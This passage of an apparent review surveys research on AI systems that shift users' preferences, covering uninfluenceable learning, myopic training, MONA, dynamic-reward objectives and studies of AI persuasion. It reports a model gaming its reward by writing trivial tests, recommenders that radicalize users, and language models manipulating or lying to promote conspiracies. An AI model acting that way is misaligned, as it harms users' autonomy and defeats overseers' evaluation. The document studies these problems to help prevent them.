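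Armstrong and colleagues' repair is to define the target by what would have happened without the system's interference. Suppose that someone tells a program to maximize whatever reward function a certain envelope will contain in an hour. The program can write its own. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the program on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. In general, the repair picks a default policy $\bar\pi$ and sets

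$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

They tested this on a small grid where a program could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (a reward of 10 for a banker) or to a stethoscope (a reward of 1 for a doctor). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary program, by its own reckoning | Ordinary program, true score | Repaired program |
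|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each random and independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary program avoided asking. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it preferred a half chance of earning 10 to the 1 it could earn after hearing "doctor." An assistant that learned its goals this way might avoid questions whose answers would make the user harder to satisfy. When the answers were random, the ordinary program asked the father because he was closer. The researchers had made asking the mother the default, so the program was wrong whenever she disagreed with him. If they had made asking the father the default, it would have been right every time.

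Making the learning process uninfluenceable also makes the system hard to correct. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a developer who wants an uninfluenceable one has to settle a great deal in advance.

Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that counterfactual repairs would work for recommenders, because such repairs assume that the user's real preferences don't affect what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet that condition, since it learns from clicks, which depend on those preferences. They consider it more promising to score recommendations with a separate, frozen model of the user. Farquhar and colleagues treat this approach as a path-specific objective with unchanged preferences as the default. But a recommender scored this way would keep offering little political content to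 someone who had become interested in politics independently.

### Systems that ignore the future

Polarizing a user reduces the simulated news recommender's clicks now and increases them later, so a myopic system should have no reason to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether supposedly myopic systems do avoid polarizing users. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users' interests or driving some of them away. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it.

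One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move.

| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Cooperating always lowers a program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Cooperating stands in for any investment in the future, such as shifting a user's preferences. A truly myopic program should always defect, and programs with ordinary myopic training almost always did.

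The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each copy was still optimizing only its immediate reward. The selection favored copies that happened to have acted in ways that raised their later rewards. Q-learning sometimes failed even without such selection. In three of five runs, a program that gave no weight to future rewards kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and seemed to cause the higher rewards.

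A company that trained a myopic recommender but each month kept whichever version retained the most users would apply a similar kind of selection. Checking a single model's training objective is therefore not enough.

To counter this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the programs among separate copies of the environment. Recommenders would rotate among separate groups of users, so one that had changed a group's tastes would move on before it could benefit, and a competitor would get the extra clicks. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary myopic training in most of the tests, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten programs and very frequent selection. Swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made recommenders more accurate but had also made their users' interests drift further.

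Even a perfectly myopic system would have some incentive to influence users, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives clickbait as an example. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which reduces later engagement. A system that considers only the next click would choose clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it. According to the paper, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

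Shortening the horizon removes some incentives to influence people but exposes others, and lengthening it brings back the original problem. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterward, so the system breaks even by converting him over two steps and gains over three or more. They also prove a more general result for cases with one irreversible change in preferences. A system with a long enough horizon will make the change if the changed user can yield a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged one.

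Assistants have the same difficulty. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, argues that training on immediate preferences reinforces agreement and validation even when this worsens longer-term outcomes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead trained a dialogue system for a long-term outcome, the predicted chance that users would keep coming back. In simulated conversations, optimizing that prediction directly had less than half the effect of optimizing a mixture of more immediate signals, because the predicted chance of a distant return varies little from one possible reply to another. This weakens the incentive to change users over the long term, but developers can get around it by using the mixture, which did raise predicted retention.

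Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to get foresight without a long horizon. Their system optimizes one step at a time, but the reward for each step includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A},$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. They prove that, when choosing an action, such a system has a control incentive on the current state, the current reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. A user's preferences next month belong to a later state.

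MONA was tested on a language model that wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code would pass, so its measured reward was high even though its code did badly on independent tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was much better. The ordinarily trained model had shaped the standard used to evaluate it, as a recommender does when it changes its users' tastes, though test cases are much easier to check than tastes.

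MONA does not prevent flattery, because a single flattering reply can earn immediate approval. It also leaves an incentive to manipulate the overseer, so the overseer should not be the user whose preferences are at risk. Its creators did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, since it could also prevent a model from learning good strategies that no overseer understands.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action, or the incentive to plan ahead for reward can return. Suppose a company asks users a month later whether its assistant's advice worked out. Training on those ratings would reward the assistant for changing what users want in the meantime. The company could avoid this by using the ratings only to evaluate the assistant.

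### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | A causal diagram and a forecast of preferences under a default | Blocks welcome influence too |
| Uninfluenceable learning | A default fixed in advance and a way to infer what people would have said under it | Hard to correct later |
| Myopic training | Assurance that no other part of the process selects for long-term results | Rewards clickbait and flattery |
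| Context swapping | Separate groups of users | Worked poorly in a simulated news service |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge an action's future effects before they happen | The system can still gain by misleading the overseer |

Path-specific objectives and uninfluenceable learning still require a company to estimate what people would have wanted or said under some default, and the networks built for the penalty method were less accurate at that kind of estimate than at forecasting ordinary shifts. Myopic training needs no model of the user, so it is the easiest method to adopt, provided that the company controls how it selects among versions. It at least rules out strategies that give up clicks now to make the user more profitable later. For an assistant, MONA seems the better choice if the company can pay independent overseers, because it can still reward advice that helps only later.

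### Shifts that happen without an incentive

A system can change people's preferences even when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic. With any of the three defaults, users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

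The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable," meaning that influence not aimed at changing those preferences is unlikely to do harm. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. The small shift in opinions on X, if it was a by-product of ranking by engagement, is modest evidence against this. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a case in which the content that users find most interesting happens to radicalize them. A recommender that served their current interests would radicalize them without gaining anything from the change.

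In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues dispute that ignoring changes in preferences removes the incentive to cause them. They adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored only by his original ambition would push him into poetry and so turn him into someone who wants to stop. By Farquhar and colleagues' definition, the assistant has no incentive to change his preferences, because the change itself earns it nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive exists whenever every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. The assistant has an incentive by that definition, but its effect on the man is the same under both.

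Preventing every side effect would also be a mistake. Krueger and colleagues point out that it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change people's preferences, rather than an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A limit on the total shift, like the one that Kanwal and Tran propose, would restrain side effects as well as changes that earn the system a reward, but it would also restrain changes that users welcome. A company that removes the incentive still has to measure what happens to its users. It can't use the causal diagram to decide whether to discount an accidental shift less than one that earned its system a reward, because that is a moral question.

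## Choosing whether the earlier, later or unshaped self judges the system

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. They then make the case harder by supposing that the developer trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with fast food and with her assistant, though the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

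A developer who trains the assistant on Alice's satisfaction at the end has chosen the later Alice as the judge, whether or not anyone thought of it as a choice. Judging the assistant by what she first asked for would discount her later preferences completely, giving them a weight of zero. The developer could also use the preferences Alice would have now if she had never had the assistant.

### A model in which evaluations can change

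Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system starts in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s, a, s')$. The reward function $R$ never changes. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward version, which adds the person's "cognitive state," $\theta$. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as $s$:

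$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The cognitive state $\theta$ covers whatever affects how a person evaluates the system's actions, including beliefs and moods, so a change in $\theta$ isn't always a preference shift. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief or mood should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that current methods of learning reward functions from people can distinguish the two.

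Because there are several reward functions, one policy can have several scores. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a particular $\theta$ if it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

which is the expected total when that one version of the person scores every step. A process is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal for every $\theta$ that the person could reach. The model assumes that the developer knows all the reward functions and how each action changes the person. No real developer does, but the assumption shows that the ambiguity would remain even with perfect information.

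Bob, the user from the earlier example, scores a step of conspiracy content at −100 now and would score it at 100 after conversion. He scores a step of being left alone at 10 now and would score it at −100 after conversion. One step of the content converts him, and one step without it turns him back. The totals over three steps are as follows.

| Evaluation used | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content every time |
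|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 30 | −300 |
| Bob after conversion | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

The two versions of Bob want opposite policies, so the process is normatively ambiguous. A recommender trained on long-term engagement would follow the bottom row. The first step loses 100 and each later step gains 100, so conversion yields a net gain from the third step onward.

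Carroll and colleagues argue that summing Bob's scores makes sense only if the total across different times is meaningful, and if 100 from the converted Bob means as much as 100 from the original one. Without those assumptions, it isn't enough to defend this result by saying that the converted Bob enjoys himself and 100 is more than 30. Letting each Bob adjust his scores doesn't help. The original Bob could say that his −100 was for a single step, and that he would score a lifetime of this content at −10,000. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

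A system that adds up momentary scores can act against a preference that a person's earlier and later selves share. In another example from the paper, someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the same person would score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20, so both versions would rather be left alone. Yet leaving the person alone for three steps totals 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximizes the total will therefore influence the person, which neither version wants. Whether the person has gained anything depends on whether they are now happier or have only started giving higher scores, and the scores alone don't show which.

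### What goes wrong when the earlier self decides

A system can gain by changing a user's preferences even if its score depends only on the preferences the user started with. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, a would-be poet adapted from Parfit. An assistant that serves only his early ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although the Derek who lives that life scores it at −10 per step. The assistant would behave the same way if he scored it at −1,000, because his later evaluation never enters the calculation.

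Judging the system by a person's earlier preferences can also trap the person in them. Suppose the developer learned Bob's reward function after he had already become a conspiracy theorist. The system would show him conspiracy content forever. If he recovered by chance, it would convert him back, although he would now object. Retraining the system from time to time might not free him, because if he were still converted, he would ask for more. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in," adapting a term that other writers use for whole societies. They expect the same problem with a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the user would soon have begun to question them.

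Lock-in can block trivial changes too. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking video game in which a player and a robot make soup together, and the player comes to enjoy whichever task they do. At first, the player cares only about carrying plates. A robot that served those initial tastes would have a reason to keep the player from putting onions in the pot, even when adding onions would improve the team's score. A robot that served the player's tastes at each moment would have a reason to make the player like onions. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy. The robot could block the plates until the player gave in and learned to like onions.

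### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give a system whose users can change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Case for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | That is the self living through the moment | Rewards creating a self that gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to the whole period | People often judge better in hindsight | Gives the system a free hand to produce an approving self |
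| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Seems to remove any gain from changing people | Lock-in, or a miserable later self |
| Natural-shift reward | The one the person would have developed if the system had done nothing | Allows for ordinary change | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, using only policies that leave their natural development unchanged | Rules out influence altogether | Often permits little except inaction |
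| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The system can't plan to profit from a later self | Some harmful influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One that the developer considers correct | Works if the choice is right | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | No self does worse than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

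Several familiar training methods resemble one of these. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement approximate real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If a developer treats each answer as a single action, RLHF looks more like myopic reward. Path-specific objectives that simulate how preferences would have developed are a form of natural-shift reward, as is the part of the 2022 penalty that uses a random feed as its baseline. Carroll and colleagues describe these matches as approximate. Ordinary training data mix ratings from many people in many states of mind, so the real objective is usually an unplanned blend.

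Under final reward, the best policy pushes Derek into poetry until the last step and then stops. He gives up writing, recovers his old ambition, and looks back with approval on a period he hated at the time. Developers face the same problem if they plan to ask users later whether an assistant's advice worked out, because the timing of the question determines which preferences users judge the advice by.

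Under natural-shift reward, the system would leave Bob alone, because without it he would never have become a conspiracy theorist. The objective fails with Derek for a similar reason. Without the assistant he would never have tried poetry, so he would still have his ambition, and the objective uses that ambition to score a life he has come to hate. Under myopic reward, the assistant also pushes him into poetry, because his ambition favors the next step.

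It is also hard to know whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but it ranked videos by how long they were likely to keep the user watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a recommender on the results of its own choices, and the recommender predicts accurately enough, it ends up with the best long-term policy without planning ahead.

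The results of privileged reward depend on which self the developer picks. Of the other objectives, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone, and they do so by having the system do nothing in both cases. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a developer has picked an objective, the problem reduces to an ordinary one with a fixed reward function. The developer can then use standard methods to search for the best policy, but those methods can't help with picking the objective.

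### Requiring every self to agree

ParetoUD rests on a condition that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. If $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing, a policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. Each self compares its own score under the policy with its score under inaction, so nobody has to decide whether a score of 100 means the same thing for different selves.

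The condition works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would rank whichever career they ended up in first, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. For Bob, only inaction meets the condition. The original Bob scores a step of conspiracy content 110 lower than being left alone, so he vetoes any policy that includes even one such step.

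Every self the person could become has a veto, including selves that only manipulation would create. Suppose the system could also teach Bob to check sources. The original Bob would welcome that, but the conspiracy theorist he might have become would hate it, so the policy fails, even if nobody ever converts Bob, as long as the system could have. A more persuasive system can produce more selves with vetoes, so the rule leaves it fewer ways to help, and an assistant that can say anything might be allowed to do very little.

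Doing nothing is also hard to define for a product that has to show something. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content have compared them with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform. A policy could be unambiguously better than one of these baselines but not another.

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is very conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, the developer might reconsider whether to build the system. That question is reasonable for an engagement feed but less helpful for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change. ParetoUD seems more useful as a check than as an objective. If some version of a user would be worse off than with no system, the developer should be able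 to explain why that version's evaluation counts for less.

### Giving each self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. To apply this to Bob, we can give the original Bob's evaluation a weight of 1 and discount the converted Bob's to a weight of $d$. Per step, leaving him alone is then worth $10 - 100d$, and showing him conspiracy content is worth $-100 + 100d$. Leaving him alone scores higher only if $d$ is below 0.55.

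So equal weights would lead the system to convert Bob. The original Bob's scores for the two actions differ by 110 and the converted Bob's by 200, so the converted Bob's preference outweighs the original's. This calculation counts the converted Bob even if he never exists. Counting only the selves who do exist reverses the result. With equal weights, leaving Bob alone is then worth 10 per step, while a step of conspiracy content averages 0 across the two selves. A developer would need a rule for whether to count selves who may never exist, as well as a set of weights.

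Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward but doubt that it is ready for decisions with many steps. If people reassess the weights at every decision, they may abandon plans made under the earlier weights. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the values. Bob's dislike of conspiracy content may already include his opinion of becoming a contented conspiracy theorist, in which case a separate weight would count that opinion twice. Furthermore, Pettigrew is writing about people deciding about their own lives. A company that sets weights for its users has a stake in the answer, because a future self who watches more is worth more to it.

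*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the theory to AI assistants. An assistant that learns only from a user's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones, which the paper warns could keep people from the experiences through which they grow. In its simulations, anchoring assistants more strongly to past preferences consistently made the population worse off. The paper suggests that updating the assistant's model of the user more quickly could offset some of the harm. That would help people who change for their own reasons, but if the assistant caused the change, quicker updating would only make it adopt the shaped preference sooner.

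A weighted average also assumes that each self has consistent preferences. A forum post, *The self-unalignment problem*, points out that people have conflicting motives even at a single moment. Alice might want the fast food and wish she didn't, even as she orders it. The post adds that consulting people's preferences about their preferences can just move the conflict to those higher-level preferences.

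### Limits instead of a single judge

Kanwal and Tran build on the dynamic-reward framework, but they limit how the system may change a person instead of choosing one self to judge it. Within those limits, the system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being. One limit is the cap on the total shift in preferences. The system also may not create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants and longer-term values, leave them with too much regret at the end, or make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate on average. When its estimate of what the person wants is uncertain, it should keep their options open.

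The limits address different problems. If Derek were still writing at the end, he would regret it, so the limit on regret should protect him. It wouldn't protect Bob, who has no regrets once converted, but the limit on false beliefs would if the conspiracy theories are untrue. This is an advantage over the eight objectives, which use only people's scores and ignore whether their beliefs are correct. But each limit needs a measure and a threshold, and Kanwal and Tran leave most of these open. They acknowledge that how people would have developed without intervention is a poor standard when that course involves addiction or violence. They also accept that alignment stays underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

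### When the later answer is only noise

When a user's answers change, the developer may not have two different selves to choose between. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices per session. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed more often when the trade-offs were harder.

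No AI system was trying to influence these people, and the study lasted two weeks at most. A developer who compared users' answers at sign-up with their current answers would therefore find some differences even if the product had no effect. Choices about music may be more or less stable than choices about kidneys, so a company would have to measure how often answers change for its own product, perhaps by asking some users the same question twice within a few days.

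Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Many people relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired, which would make their earlier choices the better guide, or working out what they really thought, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which from the choices alone, and they conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

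### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is up and energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it.

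Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob, and the actions have the same effects on her, so any rule that uses only this information must treat the two alike. Under real-time and final reward, Bob is converted and Diana gets off the couch. Under initial reward, natural-shift reward and ParetoUD, both stay as they were. With a weighting like Pettigrew's, a developer would have to set $d$ below 0.55 to protect Bob and above 0.55 to have the trainer nudge Diana, and nothing in the scores could justify using different values.

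People may disagree about Diana's case. Carroll and colleagues themselves worry that the nudge could be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want some peace. But their argument requires only one pair of cases with the same structure and different right answers. If a system might meet either case, any rule based on structure alone will get one of them wrong.

One objection is that the model is incomplete, and that Bob's and Diana's numbers would differ if it included everything relevant about them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on what the model leaves out, but they think developers will rarely manage to include it all, particularly for systems that deal with every part of people's lives. Someone would also have to decide which facts are relevant, which requires a moral judgment about what makes a change legitimate. Knowing the size and direction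 of a shift, and how satisfied the later self is, isn't enough to make that judgment.

Suppose instead that the trainer gets Diana moving by lying about her medical test results, and that the content that converts Bob concerns a real cover-up and is backed by court documents. Many people would now trust Diana's new enthusiasm less and Bob's new views more, although every number is still the same. Diana ends up wanting the same thing in both versions, which suggests that how a preference came about can matter apart from what it is for. Bob's case is less clear, because his beliefs are now true as well as better supported. To treat these cases differently, a developer needs a record of what the system told each person as well as how they rated it.

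## Testing how the preference came about

Under an origin test, whether a preference counts depends on how it came about, not on what the person prefers. A developer could discount a preference if it wouldn't exist without the system, if the system or its owner gained from creating it, or if the system created it by deception or other objectionable means. Four imaginary users illustrate where these tests give different results.

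- The jazz listener never cared for jazz until a music service began mixing it into their feed, and now goes to concerts. The service trains its feed to keep subscribers, and jazz fans rarely cancel. (The example follows one by the researcher Nora Ammann.)
- The conspiracy user clicked on a video about a secret government plot. The platform recommended more, several of them with invented evidence, and the user now wants little else. The recommender predicts only the next click, and the user clicks and watches no more than before, so neither the recommender nor the platform has gained.
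- The companion user subscribes to a chatbot that its maker designed to be warm because warmth kept people paying. This user wants the nightly conversations more each month and enjoys them less.
- The corrected patient refused a treatment in the false belief that it causes infertility. A clinic's assistant showed them the evidence, and they now want the treatment. The clinic earns money from it.

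| | Causal test | Incentive test | Means test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz listener | Discount | Discount | Probably keep |
| Conspiracy user | Discount | Keep | Discount |
| Companion user | Depends on the comparison | Discount | Discount in part |
| Corrected patient | Discount | Discount | Keep |

### Whether the system made the difference

The causal test discounts every induced preference shift, so nobody has to judge whether a shift was good. This is a problem in the case of the corrected patient, whose new preference wouldn't exist without the assistant. Ignoring that preference would mean acting on a refusal that was based on a mistake. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns set out to change what people want. They add that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology, which is a narrower objection than objecting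 to all influence.

The causal test also needs a comparison, and different comparisons give different results. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that resembles the patient's case. It recruited 1,297 parents whose children, as far as they knew, had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. Some parents received no message, some read government health material, and others spent at least three minutes with a chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination. Compared with no message, the chatbot in its standard style raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.48 standard deviations, and the government material raised it by 0.53.

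The chatbot made a clear difference if these parents would otherwise have read nothing, but apparently none if they would have read the leaflet. After 45 days, the chatbot's effect was no longer detectable, but the leaflet still had a modest effect.

The same difficulty arises with the companion user. Without any chatbot, this user would have no wish for nightly conversations with one, but they might well have developed the same pattern with a colder chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of the warm model's users who showed this pattern probably would have shown it with a colder model too.

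A strict causal test can even miss manipulation. Suppose a rival platform would have drawn in the conspiracy user a month later if the first had not. The user would have ended up with the same preference anyway, so the test would give no reason to discount it, even though the first platform actually produced it.

After someone has chosen the comparison, an experiment still gives only an average effect, as it did for opinions on X, and logs don't give even an average.

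### Whether anyone gained from the change

The incentive test applies the idea of a control incentive in a new way, as a reason to discount preferences that have already changed. The argument for the test is that a company that profits from a changed preference has a motive to create that preference whether or not the change is good for the user.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It gives a good reason not to rely on incentives alone. A system that chooses the order of math exercises earns its reward by changing what students believe about math, and it would be useless if it didn't. Students can consent to this, as can someone who asks a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. The clinic's assistant is in the same position. If profit alone justified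 a discount, we would have to discount the preferences that any paid teacher shapes in students.

The test also lets harmful changes through. The conspiracy user's new preference, for example, is a side effect that nobody gained from. A language model can likewise pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data, without being rewarded for them. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that an auditor has to examine the whole training setup, not only the objective.

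The incentive test also gives an odd result for the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Their participants' growing interest in AI companionship would pass because the researchers were running a study, not selling subscriptions, but the same interest would fail if a commercial app had created it. Who profits may affect what a company is entitled to do with a preference, but it doesn't change how well the preference fits the person's life.

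Requiring intent as well as an incentive would narrow the test. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to separate purposeful manipulation from the incidental kind. By one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Accidental influence would then pass the test, but the math tutor would still fail. Applying this definition would also require access to the system's internal model of the world, which researchers usually can't extract from a neural network.

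It is also unclear whose gain counts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute an incentive or intention to an AI, based on its designers, the product, its user, or foreseeable effects. The clinic's assistant may have earned no reward for the patient's decision, and its designers may have charged a flat fee, so that only the clinic gained.

To apply the test, an auditor needs the reward function, the training data, the company's rules for selecting new versions, and some of its accounts. User logs contain none of these. When Twitter published parts of its recommender in 2023, it withheld the models' weights (the numbers set by training), which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important component for such an audit. Companies also have little reason to look, because evidence of manipulation would damage them. Still, an auditor with access to a company's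 records could apply the test before release and without studying any users. The test is therefore useful for deciding which systems to investigate, but it is a poor way to decide which preferences to discount.

### Whether the means were acceptable

The means test comes closest to most people's reactions to the four cases. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can evaluate, and coercion, which leaves them only one sensible option, are both open. A manipulated person, by contrast, is unaware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation and accept that manipulation can be justified, as it may be when a cafeteria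 places healthy food at eye level.

The patient's preference passes the test because the clinic's assistant gave the patient evidence to assess. The conspiracy user formed theirs on invented evidence, so it fails. But by Susser and colleagues' definition, the recommender may not have manipulated anyone, because it did not intend to deceive and other people made the videos. A developer deciding which preferences to discount should therefore ask whether deception produced the preference, even if someone other than the AI system did the deceiving.

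*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor can sometimes detect bad means of persuasion when there are no other signs of them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. The researchers measured belief on a 100-point scale and used another AI system to fact-check the model's claims. The table compares an experiment in which GPT-4o was free to lie with one in which its instructions required accurate arguments.

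| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free to lie: change in belief | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Free to lie: clearly false claims | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate: change in belief | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Told to be accurate: clearly false claims | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was free to lie, the fact-check identified which conversations had misled people, but how far their views shifted and what they thought of the model did not. The model moved people about equally far whether it promoted or opposed the theory. Participants thought the model promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one opposing it, and they rated the two about equally unbiased.

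But a fact-check misses much of what makes persuasion misleading. The model that had to be accurate still raised belief by 4.6 points, even though about nine in ten of the theories were false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. Values are harder to check than facts. Sharma and colleagues imagine an assistant that subtly pressures someone into ranking economic needs above a forest they know is ecologically important. The assistant might do this without making any false claims.

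After the conversations that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues had the model correct its own false claims. In the experiment where GPT-4o had been free to lie, belief in the theory then fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the conversation. So the beliefs were easy to reverse, but because the correction left people more skeptical than they had been at the start, it is an imperfect way to find out what they would have believed without the lies.

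A transcript full of manipulative tactics doesn't establish that the tactics worked. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate the harm of the process, which occurs whenever a system tries to get around someone's reasoning, from the harm of the outcome. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while another had the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive.

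In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions on policy. People were less likely to move toward the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. But they suggest that discounting every opinion formed in a conversation where the model appealed to guilt would discount some opinions that people formed because of a good argument.

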